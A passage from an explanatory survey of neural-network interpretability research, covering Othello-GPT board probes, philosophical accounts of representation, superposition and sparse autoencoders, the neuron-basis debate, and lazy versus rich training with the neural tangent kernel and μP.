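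For the intervention, they changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then ran the rest of the network on the edited activations. They compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data led to them.

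### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the black-or-white probes.

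The two codings contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A linear probe cannot compute this even if it can read both, but a probe with a hidden layer can, which explains the earlier result. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players in these terms.

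Using the right variable, Nanda and colleagues could edit a square's state with a single addition. They added the square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream and got 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the older method. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

The network sometimes computes the correct moves before it has computed the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game, where the correct moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Such positions became more common towards the end, when most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves and a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside other methods.

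*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism", which means that operations on the world should have counterparts in the model. Othello-GPT only partly meets this standard. Its activations match the board at each point in the game, but its eight layers can't update the board one move at a time, since that would take up to 60 layers. It has to compute each position afresh from the list of moves.

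### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers distinguish representation from information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both objects' temperatures carry information about their surroundings, but only the thermometer has the function of showing temperature, so only the thermometer can give a wrong reading.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this into three conditions for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property, so that errors in it can explain failures at the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third as a requirement,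 arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

In Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), as the philosopher Egan summarises it, a system must have a task function, meaning something it is for as a result of processes such as evolution or learning. An internal state then represents a feature of the environment if it correlates with that feature or matches its structure in a way that helps with the task, and if the system processes the state by an algorithm crucial to the task.

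Othello-GPT meets most of these standards. The probes, compared with probes of an untrained network, show that its hidden layers carry information about the board, and the edits show that the network uses it. Training on legal games gave it the task of predicting legal moves. The evidence only partly meets Shea's requirement of an algorithm, because researchers have traced only some of the steps from the moves to the board and from the board to the prediction.

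The evidence for misrepresentation is less clear. After an edit, the activations encode a board that isn't the real one, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. This error has the right kind of consequence, but the experimenters caused it. Spontaneous errors, where the network gets a square wrong and then makes the illegal prediction that follows from the mistake, would better support Harding's condition, but they are rare in a network that is wrong once in 10,000 moves. The result also depends on how one decides what the activations encode. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that if only linearly readable information counts as usable, then the mistakes of the best possible linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. On that view, Othello-GPT would have misrepresented a quarter of the squares when researchers probed for black and white, but almost none when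 they probed for "mine" and "yours".

### Whether a feature's history matters

On Shea's account, an exact copy of a trained network that came about by accident would represent nothing at first, because it would have no history to give it a task. Philosophers call such cases "swamp creatures". In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that a feature that has responded to many contexts since early in training is a different scientific object from one that merely looks similar at the end.

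One study examined two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven points in training. At each point it used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. It then matched features across time by what the features responded to. In the smaller model, 51 features were stable at four or more of the six points after the start, and 37 of these were already present after the first 1% of training. Removing the 51 features together raised the model's loss by 0.90. Removing 49 less stable features that occupied similar positions in the final model raised it by 0.57, but the margins of error overlapped. In the larger model, the corresponding increases were 0.52 and 0.14, a clearer difference.

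This shows that a feature's history helps predict its importance, but not that the history is part of what the feature is. The effect of removing the feature depends only on the final weights, so it would be exactly the same in the accidental copy.

The same experiment also suggests that the features people can interpret may not be the ones the model uses most. An automatic labelling procedure found reasonably clear meanings for 32 of the 51 features, such as words that open a sentence. Removing those 32 raised the loss by only 0.001. The other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, accounted for almost all of the effect on the loss, although the estimate for them is very uncertain.

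### A test for symbolic structure

A board has a fixed set of squares, but sentences and formulas combine the same parts in different arrangements. If a layer simply added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this with a scheme that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1987. Each part (a filler, such as "cats") has a vector f, and each position (a role, such as "subject") has a vector r. The representation of the whole is

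E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which ties the filler to its role.

Their method, DISCOVER, fits this formula to a trained network's activations, replaces the activations with the formula's output, and checks whether the network still gives the right answer. They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the role was a letter's position counted from both ends, the formula preserved at least 97.3% of correct answers on average for every combination of task and architecture, and over 99% for all but one. A version in which every letter had the same role did badly on these networks but well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

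McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input with the formula's output. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

They also edited single parts. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its role and added its vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" to the subject, which should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average.

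A network could instead store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated items. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as C in third place, and then tested the formula on them. If the items were unrelated, the best strategy would be to put the n unfamiliar letters into the n empty places at random, which is right once in n! tries. The formula did clearly better than random guessing in nearly all cases, although not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

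The match isn't exact, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are only approximately symbolic. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a complicated sentence from the vector at its full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's approximations of them, as if the formula had removed noise from a pattern the decoder already relied on.

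The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves. A good fit shows that those roles are sufficient, but a simpler set might fit equally well, since position counted from both ends includes position counted from either end. The formula describes the finished vectors but doesn't explain how the network computes them. A network with this structure may also fail on new combinations. Earlier studies found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may build the shared structure only for combinations that appeared in training.

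## How a layer arranges many features among its neurons

A layer usually has to encode many features at once, and it can divide them among its neurons in different ways. The input layer of Hinton's family-tree network used a local code, with one unit for each of the 24 people. The six hidden units for people used a distributed code, in which each person has a pattern across several units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Six on-off units can represent only six people with a local code, but up to 2⁶ = 64 with a distributed one. A distributed code can also give similar people similar patterns, so what the network learns about one person carries over to others.

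Whether a code counts as local depends on what it encodes. The family-tree layer was a distributed code for people, but the unit that separated English from Italian people was close to a local code for nationality. Researchers now have a similar debate about whether single neurons in language models encode recognisable things or only combinations do.

### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with m neurons are a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. A feature direction is a vector W in that space, which appears in the layer's activations when the feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produce the activations

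h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT are examples. Features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Representing features as directions suits a network because it computes mostly with weighted sums, and a single weighted sum can read a feature from its direction.

If a feature has a neuron to itself, its direction has only one non-zero entry. One reason to look for such features in a transformer's MLPs is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the directions of single neurons apart from all others. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream doesn't have one. Rotating everything that the blocks write to the stream, and undoing the rotation wherever a block reads from it, would change the stream's coordinates without changing the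 model's behavior.

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that language models generally represent things as directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into the claims that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations, with only a few active at a time. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a more operational version by Chris Olah of Anthropic, in which a model combines features by adding their vectors and represents a stronger or more certain feature with a longer vector.

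### The days of the week

Engels and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim about one-dimensional lines. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. Each circle lies in a two-dimensional plane within the activation space.

Engels and colleagues would split a circle into two one-dimensional features only if some choice of axes gave two parts that were statistically independent or never active together. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, and most points have both coordinates different from zero. The circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, because each day is a turn of about 51 degrees and Sunday leads back to Monday. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral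 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that the models use them to answer such questions.

The counterexample is limited. The feature needs two dimensions, but they form a flat plane, so weighted sums can still recover it. Engels and colleagues agree that the feature is linear in this sense.

Later work suggested that the weekdays fit the original hypothesis better than they had seemed to. If the circle were a continuous scale, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday should mean something, perhaps Wednesday night. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, and the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving a weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less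 than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction that separated late from early, outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations moved inwards along one day's direction, rather than around the circle towards the other day, and were 21–27% closer to the centre when the sentence favoured neither day. This matches Olah's description, in which a less certain feature has a shorter vector. The weekdays therefore look like seven directions that share a plane, although that doesn't explain why they are in calendar order. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently.

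Hewitt's objection to the hypothesis is broader. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four lengths, and two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Both results contradict Olah's version. However, Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that would have these effects. The results therefore show that a model can respond to a direction in a very nonlinear way, but not that it stores its own features like this. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has a defensible standard for which vectors are natural. The results count against a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, but are compatible with a weak form, that many are.

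### How polysemanticity differs from superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as poetry and dice. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons (or dimensions, for the residual stream), in directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

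A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. A poetry feature adds (1, 1) to their activations and a dice feature adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the layer has no superposition, because it has only two features for two neurons and their directions are perpendicular. Adding the two activations gives twice the strength of poetry, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the strength of dice.

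The post says a layer might also use a nonlinear code, in which the meaning of an activation depends on its size, or memorise its data in something like binary digits, where no neuron corresponds to a feature. A comment on the post adds that a neuron may encode a single concept that the observer doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics could see a neuron respond both to heat and to the mixing of two gases and call it polysemantic, when it encodes entropy.

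Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has more than enough of them to give each feature its own. The post reports small experiments, on tasks such as computing absolute values, in which such networks reached zero loss with polysemantic neurons. It nevertheless attributes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models to superposition.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy model receives n features, compresses them into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct them:

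h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature in x is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger weight for more important features. Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ therefore measures how much feature j interferes with reading feature i. It is zero if their directions are perpendicular.

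In two dimensions, at most two directions can be mutually perpendicular. When five equally important features are each active 5% of the time, training arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle, so neighbours interfere by cos 72° = 0.309 and the others by cos 144° = −0.809. The table shows what the model outputs without a bias when the active features have a value of 1.

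| Active features | Totals before the ReLU | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.309, 1.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference of −0.809, and the only errors are two false readings of 0.309. The errors can be much larger when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are active, their directions add up to a vector that points along feature 2, so the model's largest output is for feature 2, which is inactive.

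A negative bias can remove the remaining positive interference. If the squared length of every vector is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, a feature with a value of 1, active on its own, produces an output of 1 for itself and 0 for its neighbours. But the same bias and lengths reduce a value of 0.5 to 0.28, and any value below about 0.31 to 0. Training therefore reaches a compromise, with a small negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

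Without the ReLU, negative interference would be as harmful as positive interference. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear model never benefits from storing more features than dimensions, so the best it can do is keep the most important features and drop the rest.

### Why the trade pays when features are sparse

Storing five features in two dimensions causes errors mainly when several are active together, while storing only two of them causes errors whenever any of the other three is active. As features become rarer, the chance that several are active together falls much faster than the chance that any one is, because if each feature is independently active with probability p, two particular features are both active with probability p².

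The comparison can be made exact in a simplified case where every feature is either 0 or 1. A model that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average value p for the other three has an expected squared error of 3p(1 − p). The other column gives the error for the pentagon without a bias, summed over all 32 combinations of active features.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error with two features stored | Error with five in a pentagon |
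|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.18 |

The pentagon has less than half the error when features are rare and more error when they are common. Elhage and colleagues observed the same change in trained models, which stored only the most important features when all features were always active and stored more as the features became sparser. With two features and a single dimension, a model can either ignore one feature or give the two features opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that the ReLU can separate them as long as they don't occur together. As sparsity or importance changes, the best solution switches suddenly from one arrangement to the other.

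This tradeoff improves in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are perpendicular to within a small tolerance grows exponentially with d. Two features stored along such nearly perpendicular directions interfere only slightly. Interference from many active features still adds up, so sparsity remains important.

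Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. The toy model starts from a list of independent features, which nobody has for a language model. Its compressed layer h also has no activation function, which makes it more like the residual stream than a layer of MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained other small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, so the effect isn't limited to storing features.

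### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds a sparse sum of many feature directions, it should be possible to recover the directions. When a feature in the pentagon is active, it is usually the only one, so most of the nonzero activations lie on five rays from the centre. Someone who saw only these points could find the five directions without knowing what the features were.

A sparse autoencoder does this for a real layer. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. From the activations h it computes ReLU(Eh), which is a long list of feature strengths, and then reconstructs h as D·ReLU(Eh). Training minimises

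‖h − D·ReLU(Eh)‖² + λ × (a penalty on the number of active features)

The reconstruction term forces the features to account for the activations, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each column of D is then a candidate feature direction, which researchers label by looking at the inputs that activate it.

This method assumes that features are sparse and one-dimensional. Two features could span the plane of a weekday circle, but both would be active for almost every day, which the penalty discourages. So the autoencoder tends to learn many overlapping directions in the plane instead. Engels and colleagues therefore found the circles by looking for clusters of similar directions.

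The researcher also chooses how many features the autoencoder can learn. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this number to a "knob" that sets how coarse or fine the resulting picture is. The method therefore does not give a fixed count of a layer's features, even though superposition is a claim about that count.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list further drawbacks in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, the learned features can themselves be polysemantic, and following a model through training this way takes a lot of extra computation. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus over the past year from decomposing models into components to work with nearer-term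 uses in safety.

### The car and the dogs

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another neuron, which detected cars, fed into neurons that mostly detected dogs. Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

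In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The car feature is stored this way only if something downstream reads the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata reports that nothing does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this shape. In the essay's view, the cat-and-car neuron was misread too, and the late layers of InceptionV1 are confusing mainly because the architecture made deep layers learn badly, with weak tools adding to the confusion.

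Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Because the number of neurons was the same, a shortage of neurons alone cannot have made the original layer hard to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The usual account of superposition predicts that a smaller network will put more unrelated features on the same neuron. The smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons for specific kinds. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, but it depends on a judgement about which neurons are easy to interpret and comes from one family of image models.

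### Neurons in language models

A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of language-model neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Neurons in current language models usually multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of these positive and negative sides, or poles, have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

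Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata examined some small samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related features during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

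Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in each token's chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. If features were spread thinly over many neurons, removing the weak activations would probably have raised the loss more. But we can't infer much from this about whether each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that fired strongly for both poetry and dice would be kept in both cases.

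Tigges and colleagues separately studied the meaning of individual neurons. They traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activity into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which another model used to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, but the agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

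### What a neuron adds

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect, because it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream whatever makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

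Shone and Dunlap interpreted these output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes more likely later on. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be encoded across many neurons that are still individually readable. In their follow-up, single neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but steered the model about as well as trained methods.

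Arora and colleagues directly compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They looked for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that preserved the model's preference when they fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, matching the results from autoencoder features.

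Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured the MLP's output, after its neurons' vectors have been added together, instead of the individual neurons. The coordinates of this sum are not a privileged basis, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap. The result removes one argument for autoencoders, that only they give small circuits. It doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one job, since a neuron that helps with agreement may do something unrelated in other sentences.

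### Replies

The 2.9% figure came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

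Both sets of numbers can be right. A large model could use 286,000 neurons on a single word even if each neuron had one clear job. The labels might then be accurate, but nobody could follow the whole computation by reading them. The count is evidence about the size of the explanation, but it doesn't show whether individual neurons are polysemantic.

The same study qualifies the original 92.2% in two ways. First, Tigges and colleagues left the model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12%. Second, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested and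 warned that the result might not carry over.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, argues that how interpretable neurons look depends on the data. This research aims partly to explain unexpected behaviour in unusual situations. Average loss over ordinary text could rise by only 2.9% even if the discarded activations mattered a great deal in a few rare cases.

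Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the middle position that models close to full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. Every block writes to the same stream, and a single MLP usually has several times more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so compression is more necessary in the stream. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. There is also evidence from Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work. Its method for splitting an MLP's weights into separate parts yielded fewer active parts than there are neurons, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more.

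Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree about the residual stream but not about the neurons, which they describe as polysemantic. They point out that even with a perfect list of features, two features that never interact in practice can appear strongly connected, because compression makes their directions in the stream overlap. Making each neuron represent a single feature would therefore not be enough to make a model's weights readable.

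### Definitions, thresholds and facts

Some of these disagreements come from different definitions. Cammarata counts the two poles of a neuron separately. If the positive pole encodes one thing and the negative pole something unrelated, both poles count as clean, but the neuron holds two features. A high percentage of poles can therefore be clean even if the layer holds nearly two features per neuron. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement of two features in opposite directions in the toy model, where it is the simplest case of superposition.

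It is also a matter of definition whether "diy" and "do it yourself" count as one job or two, and whether to judge the "John" neuron by its inputs or its output. Researchers also have to choose how weak an activation must be before they ignore it and how large a rise in loss they will accept. Different thresholds give different percentages for the same model.

Researchers could test whether the mixtures are arbitrary. If recursive generalization is the usual cause, they should be able to observe a series of steps during training that connects a neuron's features. If the cause is superposition, unrelated features should share a neuron mainly because they rarely occur together, and a second training run could combine different ones. Researchers could also test whether small language models form coarser concepts when they have too few neurons, as Cammarata's small image models did.

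To determine whether MLPs store more features than they have neurons, researchers need a way to count features that doesn't depend on the size of the autoencoder. The 90% estimate is easier to check because other people can label the same neurons under stated rules. inneratom-ai has announced a study that will do this.

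## When training changes the hidden layers and when it does not

The hidden units of Hinton's family-tree network started with small random weights and ended up encoding nationality and generation. But a network can fit its training data while its hidden layers barely change, because tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. Researchers call training lazy if the hidden activations barely change and rich if they change a lot. A lazily trained network in effect keeps its random starting encoding and learns only how to read answers out of it, so only rich training produces feature learning.

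Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Earlier work had linked the effect to very large networks. Chizat and colleagues showed that it depends on the scale of the model's output. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes essentially any model lazy if the output starts near zero.

### A model with two weights

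A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Let its output be

f = α(ab − 1)

where a is the hidden unit's incoming weight, b is its outgoing weight and α is a multiplier that training leaves alone. The input is always 1 and there is no activation function, so a is also the unit's activation. Both weights start at 1, which makes the starting output 0, and the target is 1.

The slope of the output is αb with respect to a, and αa with respect to b. The two weights start equal, so they receive equal updates and stay equal. Training stops when α(a² − 1) = 1, which gives a = √(1 + 1/α).

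| | α = 100 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of each weight | 1.005 | 1.414 |
| Change in each weight | 0.5% | 41% |
| Change that the starting slopes predict | 0.5% | 50% |
| Output after the predicted change | 1.0025 | 1.25 |

Both versions fit the target perfectly, but the hidden activation hardly changes when α = 100 and grows by 41% when α = 1. With α = 100, the weights move so little that the slopes stay nearly constant, so a straight-line approximation predicts the result almost exactly. With α = 1, the slopes change during training, and the approximation overshoots by a quarter.

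For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if

κ = (distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is far below 1, where the curvature measures how fast the slopes change as the weights move. In the two-weight model κ is 1/(2α), or 0.005 for α = 100 and 0.5 for α = 1. A large multiplier makes κ small because it enters the slope twice and the curvature once. A starting output that is already close to the target makes κ small too, which will matter for fine-tuning.

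### The neural tangent kernel

The same straight-line approximation works for a whole network. Write θ for all its weights and biases, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f(x; θ₀) for the list of slopes of the output with respect to each of them. Then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The slopes on the right depend on the input x but do not change during training. They act as fixed features, one per weight, and training only sets the coefficient of each. This is ordinary linear regression, although the features can be very nonlinear functions of the input.

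The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their lists of slopes:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose the output for x′ is too high by e. One small gradient step on that example, with learning rate η, changes the output for x by about −ηeK(x, x′). The kernel K therefore measures how much training on one example changes the output for another. In the two-weight model it equals α²(a² + b²), which rises by 1% during training if α = 100 and doubles if α = 1.

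Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a definite limit and stays constant throughout training. The initial kernel then determines the rest of training. The loss has no poor local minima as a function of the coefficients, and for squared error there is a formula for the final network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theorists can also predict the network's test error on a given kind of data. But these results depend on the fact that the change in the hidden activations shrinks to zero as the layers widen, so they cannot explain how a unit comes to encode a person's generation.

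### Why width makes a network lazy

Consider a network with n hidden units and output

f(x) = c × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

where c is a constant. At the start the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a size of about √n. The usual choice is c = 1/√n, which gives a starting output of about 1.

Training shifts all the units in directions that reduce the error, and these shifts add up without cancelling. If each of the n terms changes by δ, the output changes by c × n × δ, which equals √n × δ. Each term therefore only has to change by 1/√n to change the output by 1. With 10,000 hidden units, the required change is 0.01, and it goes to zero as the network gets wider.

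If c = 1/n instead, changing every term by δ changes the output by δ. Each unit then has to change by about 1 no matter how many units there are, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. The output starts close to zero, at about 0.01 with 10,000 units, but this does no harm.

Chizat and colleagues trained networks with 1/√n and 1/n scaling on 100-dimensional inputs. As they added hidden units, the test error grew in the networks with 1/√n scaling and stayed close to zero in those with 1/n scaling. They accept that networks with standard starting weights become lazy if they are wide enough, but argue that networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit.

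### The maximal update parameterisation

The designer of a deep network has to set the scale of each layer's starting weights and learning rate. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu worked out how these scales should depend on the network's width. Under their scheme, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), training changes every layer as much as possible without making the activations or the output grow indefinitely as width increases.

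The follow-up paper, *Tensor Programs V* (2022), illustrates the problem using a network of n hidden units with one input, one output and no activation function. In the standard scheme, the incoming weights start at a typical size of 1 and the outgoing weights at 1/√n. Under μP, the outgoing weights start at 1/n, and the learning rate is n for the incoming weights and 1/n for the outgoing ones. The table shows one gradient step for n = 10,000 and an input of 1. In it, θ now stands for the amount by which the output was too low.

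| Scheme | Change in output | Change in a typical incoming weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | about 10,000θ | 0.01θ |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | about θ | 0.000001θ |
| μP | about 2θ | about θ |

With a learning rate of 1, the standard scheme overshoots by a factor of 10,000. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network prevents the overshoot, but then only the outgoing weights learn and the hidden layer stays frozen. μP avoids both problems by giving the two layers different learning rates.

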